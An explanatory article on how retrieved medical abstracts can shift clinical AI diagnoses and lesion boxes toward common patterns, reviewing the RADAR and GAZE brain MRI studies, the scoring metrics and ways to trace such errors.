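# When retrieved medical literature misleads a clinical AI system: errors in diagnosis and lesion localisation, and how to test for them

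## How clinical AI systems use retrieved literature

In retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, a program searches a document collection and adds the results to a language model's input before the model answers. Clinical AI systems use it to draw on journal abstracts, case reports and guideline passages when assessing a patient. The retrieved text can supply knowledge the model lacks, but it also describes other patients. When several diseases share terms, signs or affected structures, the system may report the presentation most common in the retrieved text instead of what the patient's own image or signs show. This can lead to a wrong diagnosis, a wrong location for the lesion (the damaged area), or both.

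Developers add retrieval because a language model's knowledge is limited to the fixed body of text it learned from. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a review of 251 studies, lists further weaknesses: models make statements without factual support, do not explain how they reached an answer, and cannot see a patient's records or a hospital's own guidelines. Developers could instead train the model further on new material, but *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this requires access to the model's internal parameters, which the makers of closed models do not give, and can damage abilities the model already had. With retrieval, developers can update the documents without changing the model. Clinicians can also read the passages behind an answer, and *An Agentic System for Rare Disease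 Diagnosis* (2025) includes this kind of traceable reasoning among its requirements for clinical use.

Scientific literature is the most common source. Of the 251 studies, 90 used it, typically through PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical abstracts. Sixty-eight studies used clinical guidelines, and only 24 studies addressed safety.

### One case from scan to answer

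Suppose an MRI scan shows a single lesion, three centimetres across, in the corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. The lesion takes up contrast dye in an incomplete ring along its edge. A doctor gives the scan and a short history to a vision-language model and asks for a diagnosis and a box around the lesion. The model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so it gives the box as coordinates.

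The model, or a separate program, first turns the case into a search query, perhaps "corpus callosum lesion white matter enhancement". A text search doesn't use the scan, so any finding the query leaves out, such as the size of the lesion or the gap in the ring, doesn't affect which documents come back. Tang and colleagues note that a bad query produces no visible error, because the system still returns an answer, only a weaker one. PubMed may then widen the query. In an example from *A tutorial on information retrieval*, a search for "high blood pressure" also covers the subject heading "hypertension" and three narrower headings beneath it.

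Keyword search scores each document by the query terms it contains. The classic method, TF-IDF, multiplies the number of times a term occurs in a document by a measure of the term's rarity, commonly the logarithm of the ratio of all documents in the collection to those containing the term. In a collection of a million abstracts, a term that occurs in 1,000 of them has a rarity weight of 6.9 (with natural logarithms), and a term that occurs in half of them has a weight of 0.7. PubMed ranked results by this method from 2013, and *Artificial intelligence behind the scenes* reports that it later moved to BM25. In BM25, each repeat of a term adds less to the score than the one before, and a correction for length stops long documents from ranking high just because they contain more words. Keyword search takes little computation and often performs well, but it misses paraphrases. "Tumour-like" in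 a query does not match "tumefactive" in an abstract unless a list of synonyms connects them.

Embedding search avoids this problem. An embedding model converts the query and every passage into vectors, long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The system then compares the vectors by cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. Among the studies that reported a search method, Yang and colleagues counted 189 that used only embeddings, 11 that used only keywords and 24 that used both.

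Both methods rank passages by how closely they resemble the query, rather than by how well they apply to the patient. The system keeps the top few, sometimes after a second ranking that favours guidelines or reviews, and adds them to the model's input. The input then contains the patient's scan and history along with abstracts about other patients. The model uses all of this to produce a diagnosis, usually with alternatives, and the coordinates of a box around the suspected lesion.

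### Fixed pipelines and agents

The designer fixed every step of the sequence above in advance, whereas other systems leave the choice of steps to the model. Tang and colleagues call a system a pipeline if its designer sets the flow of control, even if the design includes loops, and an agent if the model determines at run time whether to search, what to search for and how often. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly contrasts a single fixed search with control over "when, what, and how" to retrieve.

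An agent working on the corpus callosum case might first guess multiple sclerosis and search for that, then either search for lymphoma or stop. Its first guess therefore affects which evidence it reads. *GAZE* (Alim, Alim and Chalcroft, 2026) describes an agent of this kind built for brain MRI.

Multi-step retrieval can improve accuracy more than a single search. In *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on 104 text-only radiology questions. Average accuracy was 67% without retrieval, 69% with a single search and 75% with a multi-step method. That method researched each possible diagnosis separately on Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, refined its queries where necessary, and compiled a report of the evidence for and against each option. Models with more than 200 billion parameters gained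 less than two points. Because the method changed both the searching and the presentation of evidence, the six-point advantage over a single search cannot be attributed to either change alone.

### Two meanings of lesion localisation

Radiologists localise a lesion by marking it on an image. *NOVA* (Bercea, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of this for rare brain disease. It contains 906 brain MRI scans covering 281 diagnoses, taken from Eurorad, a peer-reviewed collection of teaching cases. For each case, two of eight neuroradiology residents independently drew boxes around the abnormalities, and a senior neuroradiologist settled the 247 cases where they still disagreed.

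Neurologists also use "localisation" to mean working out where in the nervous system a lesion lies from the history and examination, with imaging as later confirmation (Samsudin, Manokaran and colleagues, 2024, *Systematic Localisation Based on History and Clinical Examination*). For instance, weakness of the face on one side and the limbs on the other suggests a lesion in the brainstem. Retrieval systems exist for this task too. LouiS, a teaching tool described in *Validation of an AI-Powered Educational Platform for Neuroanatomical Localization* (Fagundes, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026), matches a written description of the patient's signs against a keyword index of 619 stroke-syndrome entries. A language model then turns the best matches into a ranked list of syndromes, each with its site and the blood vessel involved. Because the answer names a site instead of drawing a box on a scan,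 it can be marked as right or wrong.

### Scoring boxes and diagnoses

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted box matches the reference box. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together, and it ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

Take two boxes of equal height, each 100 pixels wide, and slide one sideways by *d* pixels. The height cancels out, which leaves

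IoU = (100 − *d*) / (100 + *d*).

An offset of 19 pixels gives a score of 81/119, or 0.68. The score falls to 0.5 at an offset of about 33 pixels and to 0.3 at about 54. At 90 pixels it is 10/190, or 0.05, and the predicted box lies almost entirely on other tissue. Errors in size also lower the score. A box with four times the area of the lesion's box scores only 0.25 even if it contains the lesion completely.

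Mean average precision (mAP) summarises many boxes in one number. The scorer counts a predicted box as correct if its IoU exceeds a chosen threshold. The scorer then goes through the predictions from most to least confident, tracks precision (the share of predicted boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of reference boxes found), and averages precision over the levels of recall. The mAP is the mean of these averages across images or categories. mAP@0.3 uses a threshold of 0.3, and mAP@[0.5:0.95] averages the results at ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The box with an IoU of 0.68 counts as correct at 0.3 and at the four lowest of those ten thresholds, while the box with an IoU of 0.05 is incorrect at all of them.

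Bercea and colleagues tested three models for localisation on NOVA. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model from early 2025, scored 37.7% at a threshold of 0.3 and 24.5% at 0.5. At the looser threshold, it found 406 of the 1,068 reference boxes and drew 672 false ones.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's first answer is the true diagnosis, and Top-5 accuracy is the share in which the true diagnosis is among its first five answers. In the NOVA diagnosis task, the model receives a written caption of the scan and the clinical history, but not the image. Another language model then judges whether the model's answer means the same as the reference diagnosis.

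### RADAR and the gain from retrieval

The argument for retrieval is most natural for rare diseases, because they hardly appear in training data and radiologists themselves look up unfamiliar findings. In *Learning to Reason about Rare Diseases through Retrieval-Augmented Agents*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2025) built a system called RADAR that imitates this practice and tested it on the NOVA diagnosis task.

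In RADAR, a language model proposes ten candidate diagnoses from the caption and the history. From the same caption and history, a language model also writes questions, each with a keyword. For each keyword that its store of documents does not yet cover, the system fetches five reference articles and five case reports from Radiopaedia, cuts them into overlapping passages and converts these into vectors. It finds the five passages closest to each question, and a model answers the question from those passages alone. A final model reads everything, including the original ten candidates, and gives one main diagnosis and four alternatives. The steps always run in the same order, so RADAR is closer to a pipeline by the control-flow test of Tang and colleagues, although Kim and colleagues call it agentic and language models do write its searches.

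Accuracy rose for all five models that they tried:

| Model | Top-1 without retrieval | Top-1 with RADAR | Top-5 without retrieval | Top-5 with RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.9% | 54.4% | 68.1% | 75.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.6% | 48.5% | 66.2% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.2% | 43.2% | 52.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.5% | 41.9% | 54.6% | 64.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 31.0% | 38.2% | 56.2% | 64.4% |

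Extra rounds of reasoning do not seem to explain the improvement. Kim and colleagues also tested two set-ups in which several copies of GPT-4o discussed or challenged a diagnosis without retrieval. These reached 48.6% and 47.7% Top-1 accuracy, slightly below the single model.

Alim and colleagues report a much larger gain for RADAR, saying it raised GPT-4o's score from 24.2% to 54.4%. The 24.2% comes from the original NOVA study, in which Bercea and colleagues used their own set-up. Against the baseline that Kim and colleagues ran themselves, the gain is 4.5 percentage points. The other 25.7 points are the difference between the Bercea and Kim teams' results for GPT-4o without retrieval, so they are not evidence that retrieval helps.

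RADAR's task was also easier than the doctor's request in the corpus callosum case, because a radiologist had already found the lesion and described it in the caption, and the system never had to draw a box. Its scores therefore don't measure whether retrieved text would draw a model's attention to the wrong part of a scan. The scores also combine the cases where retrieval helped with those where it did harm. Kim and colleagues show a case in which retrieval corrected a wrong diagnosis, but they don't count the cases in which it replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

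### The shift toward common patterns

Several diseases could explain the lesion in the corpus callosum. *Congenital and Acquired Abnormalities of the Corpus Callosum* reports that multiple sclerosis, in which the immune system attacks the insulation of nerve fibres, typically involves this structure. Its lesions usually lie beside the brain's fluid-filled ventricles, next to the cortex, in the brainstem or cerebellum, or in the spinal cord. *Pattern Recognition of the Multiple Sclerosis Syndrome* describes a tumour-like form of the disease as a solitary lesion of at least two centimetres, centred in the white matter. About half of these lesions show an incomplete ring of contrast that opens toward the cortex. For a mass in the corpus callosum, *Multiparametric MRI* gives the main possibilities as lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells, and glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The case report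 *A 19-Year-Old Woman With Progressive Neurological Decline and Multiple Intracranial Lesions* explains that either tumour can resemble tumour-like demyelination on a scan, but usually has more swelling around it.

These overlapping conditions share terms and affected structures but differ in typical site, course or appearance. Suppose the search returns ten abstracts, seven on ordinary multiple sclerosis, two on its tumour-like form and one on lymphoma. Without the abstracts, the model draws its box around the single mass and diagnoses tumour-like demyelination. When the abstracts are added, its diagnosis for the same patient changes to "multiple sclerosis" and the box moves toward the ventricles, where the seven abstracts place the lesions.

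This shift toward common patterns moves the answer toward the presentation most frequent in the retrieved text and away from the patient's own findings. Alim and colleagues, who illustrate this with the same three conditions, suggest that weaker models move their lesion boxes in this way. The presentation most frequent in the retrieved text may not be the most frequent in the population. If seven of ten abstracts describe it, that may reflect what researchers like to publish, or one broad word in the query.

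The shift is a change, so nobody can identify it from a single answer. Models also favour common patterns without retrieval. In *Symptom-Only Localization of Brainstem Ischemia Using Large Language Models Versus Neurologists*, Beste, Dratsch and colleagues (2026) asked models to locate 109 brainstem strokes from symptoms alone. GPT-4 correctly located 57 of the 77 strokes in the pons, the most common site, but only 1 of the 16 in the medulla. Beste and colleagues think a preference for frequent sites may have inflated its overall accuracy. The input contained no retrieved text, so that preference must come from the model or the prompt, and someone who saw only the final answers could not distinguish it from a shift.

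The shift also differs from hallucination in the usual sense, where a model invents a fact or a reference. The shifted answer in the example has good grounding, meaning that the retrieved text supports it, so a reader who checked it against the abstracts would find no discrepancy. Wind and colleagues define hallucination differently, as any wrong answer that a model gives despite having relevant text. This happened in 9.4% of questions on average, a figure that would include shifted answers as well as invented ones.

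The shift can happen even when the search succeeds. In the same study, a radiologist judged the retrieved text relevant for only 48 of the 104 questions, under a strict rule that excluded any passage with incorrect or off-topic content. On average, 37.4% of all responses were correct even though the text was not relevant, and Wind and colleagues suggest that the models relied on what they had learned in training. In the corpus callosum case, the search worked as its designer intended, and all ten abstracts concern diseases that a doctor would want to consider.

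Deliberate poisoning is a different hazard, in which an attacker plants false or manipulative documents in the collection. A developer can respond by vetting sources and removing the bad ones. Here, though, all ten abstracts may be accurate, so vetting would not remove any of them.

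## The brain MRI study that found the problem

The main evidence that retrieved literature can change where a model marks a lesion comes from GAZE, a framework that lets a vision-language model examine a scan over several turns instead of answering at once. Alim and colleagues ran it on the 906 cases of NOVA, the benchmark of rare brain disease. When they gave one model access to literature search, it named the right disease more often, but its localisation score fell by almost half. If they had tested only diagnosis, the search tools would have looked like an improvement.

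### How GAZE works

GAZE withholds the reference caption that RADAR received. The model is given the image and must return a caption, a diagnosis and a lesion box together, all of which Alim and colleagues score. This joint protocol is harder, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, ranked the right disease first in 16.9% of cases under it, compared with 33.4% when it had the reference caption. The joint protocol is also closer to the doctor's request in the corpus callosum case, where nobody has yet described the lesion.

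GAZE's *Architecture*, the documentation for the released code, describes the procedure. On each turn, the program sends the model the conversation so far. The model replies with either tool calls or an answer in a fixed format, which includes a flag for whether to take another turn. The program runs any tools the model called, adds their output to the conversation and begins the next turn. It offers no tools on the last turn, so the model has to answer.

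GAZE has 25 tools. Twenty-three work on the image: they zoom, crop, rotate, adjust contrast, detect edges, measure distances or draw a trial box for the model to check. The other two search US National Library of Medicine services, PubMed for abstracts and Open-i for medical images.

The model writes its own queries, and the tool description in GAZE's *Search tools* contains the instruction "Include condition, imaging modality, and key findings." A model that follows this instruction has to name a candidate disease before it has read any search results. The Open-i tool returns the web addresses of images with their captions and other details, but it is unclear from the documentation whether the model receives the images. The search condition therefore adds captions, and possibly images, from other patients as well as abstracts.

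Alim and colleagues did not use Radiopaedia, RADAR's source, because Radiopaedia's access policy did not permit unrestricted automated use without prior permission. They suspect this reduced diagnostic accuracy somewhat, since Radiopaedia is a curated teaching resource for radiologists and PubMed abstracts contain more material irrelevant to a scan. GAZE also relies on keyword search, whereas RADAR used embeddings.

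The study compares five configurations. In the single-turn configuration, the model looks once and answers without tools. In the multi-turn one, it reasons over several turns, still without tools. The other three are also multi-turn and add the search tools, the visual tools or both. GPT-4o judged whether each diagnosis matched the reference, but Alim and colleagues did not measure how often it agreed with human raters.

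### What changed when the models could search

The search comparison covers two Google models and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an openly available model from Alibaba with 122 billion parameters. The mAP scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | mAP@0.3, single turn | mAP@0.3, with search | Top-1, single turn | Top-1, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 39.1 | 20.9 | 20.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.9 | 26.6 | 32.2% | 32.3% |
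| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.4 | 32.4 | 16.9% | 14.3% |

For the Qwen model, search also raised Top-5 accuracy from 28.7% to 36.0%, so the five answers included the true disease in about 66 more of the 906 cases. The Top-1 gain of 2.9 points, or about 26 cases, is less certain. If the two runs were independent samples of this size, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 3.8 points, which is larger than the gain. Because both runs used the same cases, the true margin is probably narrower, but its width depends on how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

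The fall in localisation is much too large to be due to chance. *Wasserstein-Aligned Localisation for VLM-Based Distributional OOD Detection in Medical Imaging* (2026), which tests localisation on NOVA without retrieved literature, reports 95% confidence intervals of about ±3 points for models run on the full benchmark. If GAZE's scores are similarly precise, chance could account for a change of four or five points between two runs. The Qwen model's score fell by 18.2 points, well beyond that range, but the two Gemini models' gains of 2.7 and 3.0 points could be noise.

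A model with search tools also gets extra turns in which to reason, so the multi-turn configuration without tools is a fairer baseline than the single-turn one. It mostly separates the effect of the retrieved material from the effect of the extra turns. The Qwen model scored 38.5 in this configuration, and search still lowered its score by 17.6 points. Gemini 3 Flash scored 29.5, and search lowered its score by 2.9 points, whereas the comparison with its single-turn score showed a gain of 2.7. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but the claim that search gave this model "a modest localisation gain" depends on the single-turn baseline.

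Failed runs further weaken the Gemini 3 Flash baseline. The released code abandons a case when repeated prompts fail to produce a correctly structured answer, and Alim and colleagues left failed runs out of the main scores. Gemini 3 Flash failed on 308 of the 906 cases in the single-turn configuration, so its score of 23.9 covers only the other 598. Scores for different configurations therefore cover different sets of patients. When Alim and colleagues compared only cases that succeeded in both configurations, the rise from single-turn to multi-turn reasoning was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). Failed runs cannot explain the Qwen result, because none of that model's runs with search failed and its low score of 20.9 covers every case.

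Alim and colleagues describe the search trade-off as model-dependent, but they did not formally test whether the effect of search differs between models. A rough calculation supports their description. Relative to the multi-turn baseline, search lowered the Qwen model's score by 14.7 points more than it lowered Gemini 3 Flash's. Each of the four scores involved has an uncertainty of three points, so the margin of error on that difference is about six points, or somewhat more given the failed runs.

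Gemini 2.0 Flash adds very little to the comparison because it used tools in only 8.2% of cases. It gave most of its answers in the tool configurations without any retrieved text, so reading the literature can hardly explain its small improvement in localisation or its small decline in diagnosis. The study therefore offers two informative tests of search, and the damage appeared in one of them.

That one result still shows that giving a system access to literature can move its diagnostic and localisation performance in opposite directions, and that the loss can be large. The evidence for why this happened is much weaker.

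### How visual tools affected the loss

The loss disappeared in the configurations with visual tools, which is a clue to its cause. The table gives mAP@0.3 for the two models that used tools regularly.

| Configuration | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Single turn | 39.1 | 23.9 |
| Multi-turn, no tools | 38.5 | 29.5 |
| Search tools | 20.9 | 26.6 |
| Visual tools | 42.1 | 46.8 |
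| Search and visual tools | 43.2 | 58.2 |

With both sets of tools, the Qwen model's localisation was slightly better than with no tools, but most of the diagnostic benefit of search was lost. Top-1 accuracy fell back to 19.8%, below the single-turn figure of 20.4%. Top-5 accuracy was 32.5%, which kept about half of the gain from search. The remaining gain may not come from the literature, since Top-5 accuracy was 32.1% with visual tools alone.

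Alim and colleagues interpret this as recovery, in which the visual tools bring the model back to the image. But the Qwen model may simply have searched less when it had both sets of tools. In that configuration it made an average of 6.1 tool calls per case, and the three tools that models called most often were all visual (reset, the brightness window and zoom). Adding search to the visual tools changed Qwen's localisation by 1.1 points, its Top-1 accuracy by 0.5 and its Top-5 accuracy by 0.4, as one would expect if the retrieved text had little influence of any kind. In that case the visual tools would have displaced the literature, and nobody could rely on them to protect a system that has to read it.

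The count of searches per case would help to settle this. GAZE records every tool call, so the information should exist in the logs.

The two sets of tools worked well together for Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 58.2 on localisation, the best result in the study, and reached 34.9% Top-1 accuracy in the same configuration. Frequent tool use did not guarantee such gains. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 11.8 calls per case and improved by 0.79 standard deviations, while two other Qwen3.5 models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, made 9 to 11 calls per case and improved by only 0.12 to 0.25.

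Alim and colleagues also report that tools help disproportionately with rare diseases. For diseases with three or fewer cases in NOVA, the share of Gemini 3 Flash's boxes with an IoU above 0.3 rose from 17% in the single-turn configuration to 58% with all tools. For diseases with ten or more cases, it rose from 25% to 68%. The rare group's gain was larger in relative terms but slightly smaller in percentage points (41 versus 43). This analysis also counts failed runs as misses, which lowers the single-turn shares. If the 308 failures fell evenly across diseases, the single-turn model located the lesion in about 26% of the rare cases that it completed. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that tools especially protect patients with rare diseases.

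### The MELAS case

Alim and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with one patient who had MELAS, an inherited disorder of the cell's energy supply that causes stroke-like episodes. The lesion appeared on the patient's scan as a bright area in the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

In the single-turn configuration, the Qwen model wrongly diagnosed glioblastoma, but the box it drew covered the abnormality, a bright cortical area, and had an IoU of 0.68 with the reference box.

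With search, the model retrieved PubMed abstracts describing the usual sites of MELAS lesions, the cortex and the tissue beneath it. It correctly changed its diagnosis to MELAS. It also moved its box toward the white matter under the cortex, which Alim and colleagues say the abstracts emphasised, and the IoU fell to 0.05.

Retrieval therefore corrected a wrong diagnosis but made a correct localisation wrong. The usual scoring rules count the first change as a helpful flip and the second as a harmful one. A doctor who knew the true diagnosis and checked only the name would have missed the localisation error.

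The case shows that the diagnosis and the lesion location can diverge within a single patient, which the averages cannot show. It is weaker evidence about the cause. The abstracts described cortical lesions as well as deeper ones, so a model that followed them faithfully could have left its box where it was. The abstracts may instead have changed only the diagnosis, and the model may then have placed the box according to what it had learned about MELAS in training. Running the model with the word "MELAS" and no abstracts would distinguish this explanation from a direct effect of the abstracts on the box.

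The diagnosis may not have come from the search. The tool description calls for a condition in the query, and if the query already contained "MELAS", the model had generated the disease name before it received any abstracts. The answers may also differ because models often respond differently to the same question from one run to the next, and one pair of answers cannot rule this out.

### How well the explanation holds up

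According to Alim and colleagues, the trade-off depends on whether a model can weigh text correctly against the image. They propose that weaker models fail at this and shift their boxes toward common patterns, though they say only that such a model "appears to" do so.

Neither of their two examples shows a model that was given abstracts on several overlapping conditions and moved its box to the site typical of most of them, as the proposal describes. The trio of multiple sclerosis, its tumour-like form and lymphoma fits the proposal exactly, but they use it to illustrate the kind of abstracts involved and do not report a patient for whom this happened. The MELAS case is a real result, but they describe the abstracts as covering one disease with two typical sites.

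The averages also don't show which way the boxes moved. A fall in mAP from 38.5 to 20.9 means that many boxes became worse, but they could have moved toward the typical site, moved somewhere arbitrary, or grown or shrunk. To test the proposal, someone would have to mark the typical site in each set of abstracts and count how many boxes moved toward it. Alim and colleagues did not publish such a count.

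They also did not vary the abstracts while holding the image fixed. The search condition added several things at once: text about the right disease, text about other diseases, captions from Open-i, a longer input and a different sequence of steps. Any of these might have made the boxes less accurate. For example, if irrelevant text of the same length made them equally inaccurate, the content of the abstracts could not be the explanation.

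The claim about weaker and stronger models is hard to assess because the ranking depends on the task. Gemini 3 Flash diagnosed more accurately than the Qwen model, with a Top-1 accuracy of 32.2% against 20.4%, but without tools it drew much worse boxes than Qwen did. Search may have reduced its localisation accuracy less partly because it had less accuracy to lose. Model size does not predict the ranking consistently either, since the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 48.2 for localisation with all tools, five points above the 122-billion-parameter model.

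#### Whether the model still had the scan

The released code suggests an alternative explanation, unrelated to how a model weighs evidence. According to the GAZE documentation, the program replaces image data from earlier turns with text placeholders to keep messages small. If this applies to the original scan, a model that searches on its first turn has access to the scan when it writes the query, but only to a placeholder when it writes its answer. It would then have to place the box using the abstracts and whatever it had noted about the image.

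The visual tools would prevent this. According to the GAZE tool reference, the program attaches the original scan again on the final turn if the model has used a tool that alters the image. Neither search tool alters the image, and the documentation mentions no such step for a run that only searches. This would produce the pattern that Alim and colleagues observed in the Qwen model, which made better diagnoses but drew worse boxes with search alone, and drew good boxes again with visual tools.

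The score of 38.5 for multi-turn reasoning does not rule out the missing scan as an explanation, even though the scan should disappear from those runs too. A model without tools has to write a structured answer on every turn, so it can draw the box on the first turn, while it still has the image, and repeat it later. A model that begins with a search may not have drawn any box before the image disappears.

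This explanation fits Gemini 3 Flash less well. It scored 26.6 with search and 29.5 without, and a model that had lost the scan should have scored lower than 26.6, unless it drew its boxes before searching. Alim and colleagues also don't report whether the code behaved this way when they ran their study. Their logs average 12 to 19 turns per case, while the released code stops at ten by default, so either the settings differed or a "turn" means something different in the logs.

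If the program dropped the scan, a developer can fix the fault by attaching it again before the final answer. That would not help if the model had the scan but gave the abstracts too much weight. The published results do not show which explanation is correct, so a hospital testing a similar system should check what is in the model's input when it draws the box.

#### Comparisons with other studies

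GAZE's scores are easier to compare with each other than with scores from other studies. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 20.2 for localisation in the original tests by Bercea and colleagues and 29.4 in GAZE's single-turn configuration, without tools. Alim and colleagues attribute the difference to prompt wording, the fixed answer structure, the service that relayed requests to the model and possibly how each team computed mAP. Diagnosis scores vary even more with the set-up. With the reference caption and no retrieved text, the same model's Top-1 accuracy was 22.1% in the original tests, 33.4% in GAZE and 45.6% in the RADAR study.

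The absolute scores may also be too high, because NOVA's cases come from a public teaching collection and Alim and colleagues cannot guarantee that the models were not trained on it. A model that had learned a case report in training might name the disease without reading the scan properly. This would affect the comparison between configurations less, since every configuration used the same model. The study also covers only brain MRI, and its tools work on flat images instead of the full three-dimensional scan.

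### Replications and newer models

The GAZE code repository lists the paper by Alim and colleagues as accepted at AIiH 2026, a conference on AI in healthcare. As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of the paper's search comparison. Replicating it should be fairly easy, since the released code includes the NOVA example and both search tools.

Other groups have repeated localisation tests on NOVA without retrieval, with similar results. Bercea and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B a score of 37.7 at the 0.3 threshold. *Enhancing Brain MRI Anomaly Detection and Reasoning with ROI Rethink* (2026) reports 37.0 for the same model, and *Wasserstein-Aligned Localisation for VLM-Based Distributional OOD Detection in Medical Imaging* reports 36.4. These scores are close enough that a drop of 18 points would be easy to confirm or refute.

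The second of these studies also tested Qwen3-VL-235B, a later and larger model from the same family. It scored 36.3, so its boxes were no better on this benchmark than those of the older model, which scored 36.4. The study's method, WALDO, raised the older model's score to 43.5 but lowered the newer one's to 31.8. An added procedure can therefore help one model and harm a closely related one even when no literature is retrieved, so the contrast between the Qwen and Gemini models in GAZE may not reflect how they handle text.

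Newer models from other companies also have trouble drawing accurate boxes. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) tested systems including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on SLAKE, a set of medical images with questions. (In the title, "grounding" means drawing boxes, not support from retrieved text.) Mean IoU ranged from 0.05 to 0.24, while a box placed in the centre of every image would have scored 0.10.

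In the same study, a small Qwen model stopped producing readable boxes in all 418 test cases after researchers trained it only on correct answers. When they added a few examples with boxes to the training data, its mean IoU reached 0.36 and its answers stayed as accurate. A good answer is therefore weak evidence that the box beside it is good, even in a system that never searches the literature. This supports scoring answers and boxes together, and it weakens any argument that uses a better diagnosis and a worse box as evidence that the text overrode the image.

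*When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) found a related effect in systems that retrieve material to help them write chest X-ray reports. Retrieval was a distinct source of findings that the patient's image did not support, and a larger source than the errors models make unaided. The study attributes the problem to the usual practice of pasting retrieved text into the model's input, which leaves the model unable to check whether a retrieved finding is present in the new image. This agrees with Alim and colleagues' explanation, although the study concerns written findings and doesn't test whether a lesion box moves.

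*The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) runs the experiment that GAZE lacks, but on everyday photographs. It introduces 200,000 questions about images and varies the text and the image separately. Its researchers add between one and 20 misleading documents, blur or crop the image, and construct pairs in which the text and the image conflict. They can then estimate how much weight a model gives to each source, and whether that weight is too high given how well the model reads the image alone. Applying the same design to NOVA would show whether the Qwen model gave the abstracts too much weight or never had a fair chance to use the scan.

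## Tracing a shifted answer to its cause

A shift toward common patterns can begin in the query, the ranking, the abstracts, or the step where the model combines the abstracts with the image. Each cause needs a different fix, so the investigator has to work out which one produced the shifted answer. Sometimes they can tell from the system's logs. If not, they can rerun the case with one thing changed, such as the query or a single abstract, and see whether the original answer returns.

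Asking the model which document shifted its answer is a poor substitute for rerunning it with documents removed. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from 2024, about nine documents on each of 200 yes-or-no questions and asked which document's removal would most change its answer. Naphade then removed each document in turn and measured the change. The model had named the right document for 26% of the questions, which is better than the roughly 11% expected from random guessing but still wrong in most cases.

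### Faults in the query, the ranking and the abstracts

The query is the easiest step to check when a system logs its searches, as GAZE does. An investigator can compare the query with the patient's findings, add any that are missing (in the corpus callosum case, the lesion's size and the gap in the ring) and search again. If the results change from ordinary multiple sclerosis to its tumour-like form, and the model's answer changes back, the query was at fault. If the results hardly change, the collection may contain little about the rare form, or the ranking may favour other documents.

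A query can also contain too much, such as the model's own first guess at the diagnosis. The abstracts then agree because of the search, so their agreement gives no information about the patient. This fault appears in the log as a disease name in a query made before the model has read any results.

In a ranking fault, the collection contains a useful document, but the search ranks it below the cut-off. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, showed how this happens in embedding search. They built pairs of documents for 250 factual questions. One document in each pair contained the answer among unrelated sentences, while the other had no answer but was short and repeated the name in the question. For a question about a video game's publisher, the document without the answer gave the game's title three times and mentioned its mixed reviews. Even the best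 embedding models ranked the document with the answer higher in fewer than 10% of pairs. A language model given the higher-ranked documents performed 34% worse than it did with no documents.

Fayyaz and colleagues designed these pairs to combine several weaknesses, so the 10% is not an estimate for PubMed searches, but the same preferences could still matter there. A short abstract that mentions multiple sclerosis in every sentence might outrank a long case report that mentions an open ring once, near the end. GAZE uses keyword search, which has different faults. Alim and colleagues also add a preference for guidelines, reviews and case reports. Guidelines and reviews mostly describe the usual presentation, whereas case reports often describe exceptions, so the effect depends on which type the search finds.

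An abstract can be accurate and still omit what matters for the patient. Suppose a paper describes 80 people with multiple sclerosis. Its abstract states that the lesions usually lie beside the ventricles, and only a table in the full text lists the six people who had a single mass in the corpus callosum. A system that reads only abstracts doesn't have access to that table. GAZE also cuts each abstract at 8,000 characters, but most abstracts are much shorter, so exceptions are usually missing because the researchers left them out, not because GAZE cut them.

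This omission is hard to trace because the logs look normal. The query was sensible, the documents were relevant and they support the answer. The investigator has to open the full papers, add the missing sentence to the abstract and rerun the case. If the system then puts the box back on the mass, the omission contributed to the error.

### Counting abstracts as observations of the patient

The model can also misuse abstracts that are complete. For example, suppose a scan shows a faint bright area, and the lesion must lie either in the cortex or beneath it (subcortical). The two sites were equally likely before the scan, and a scan like this is four times as likely if the lesion is cortical. The probability of a cortical lesion is therefore 80%.

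The system now retrieves five abstracts. Four stress a subcortical site and one stresses the cortex. Suppose the model wrongly counts each abstract as evidence about this patient, with a likelihood ratio of 2, so that each one doubles the odds of the site it stresses. The odds of a cortical lesion become

4 × 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 8/16 = 1/2,

or 1 to 2. The probability of a cortical lesion has fallen from 80% to 33%, although nobody has learned anything new about the patient.

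The mistake is using a likelihood ratio of 2 when the correct ratio is 1. Researchers would have written the same abstracts wherever this patient's lesion was, and the same query would have retrieved them, so finding them is equally likely whether the lesion is cortical or subcortical. A ratio of 2 would be right for a finding that occurs twice as often in patients with subcortical lesions as in those with cortical ones.

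The literature can still inform the prior, the estimate of how likely each site was before anyone looked at the scan. It can also help interpret the scan, for instance by showing how often lymphoma produces an open ring. In both uses, data from published patients help interpret one observation of the present patient, and reading the same fact in a second paper doesn't add another observation.

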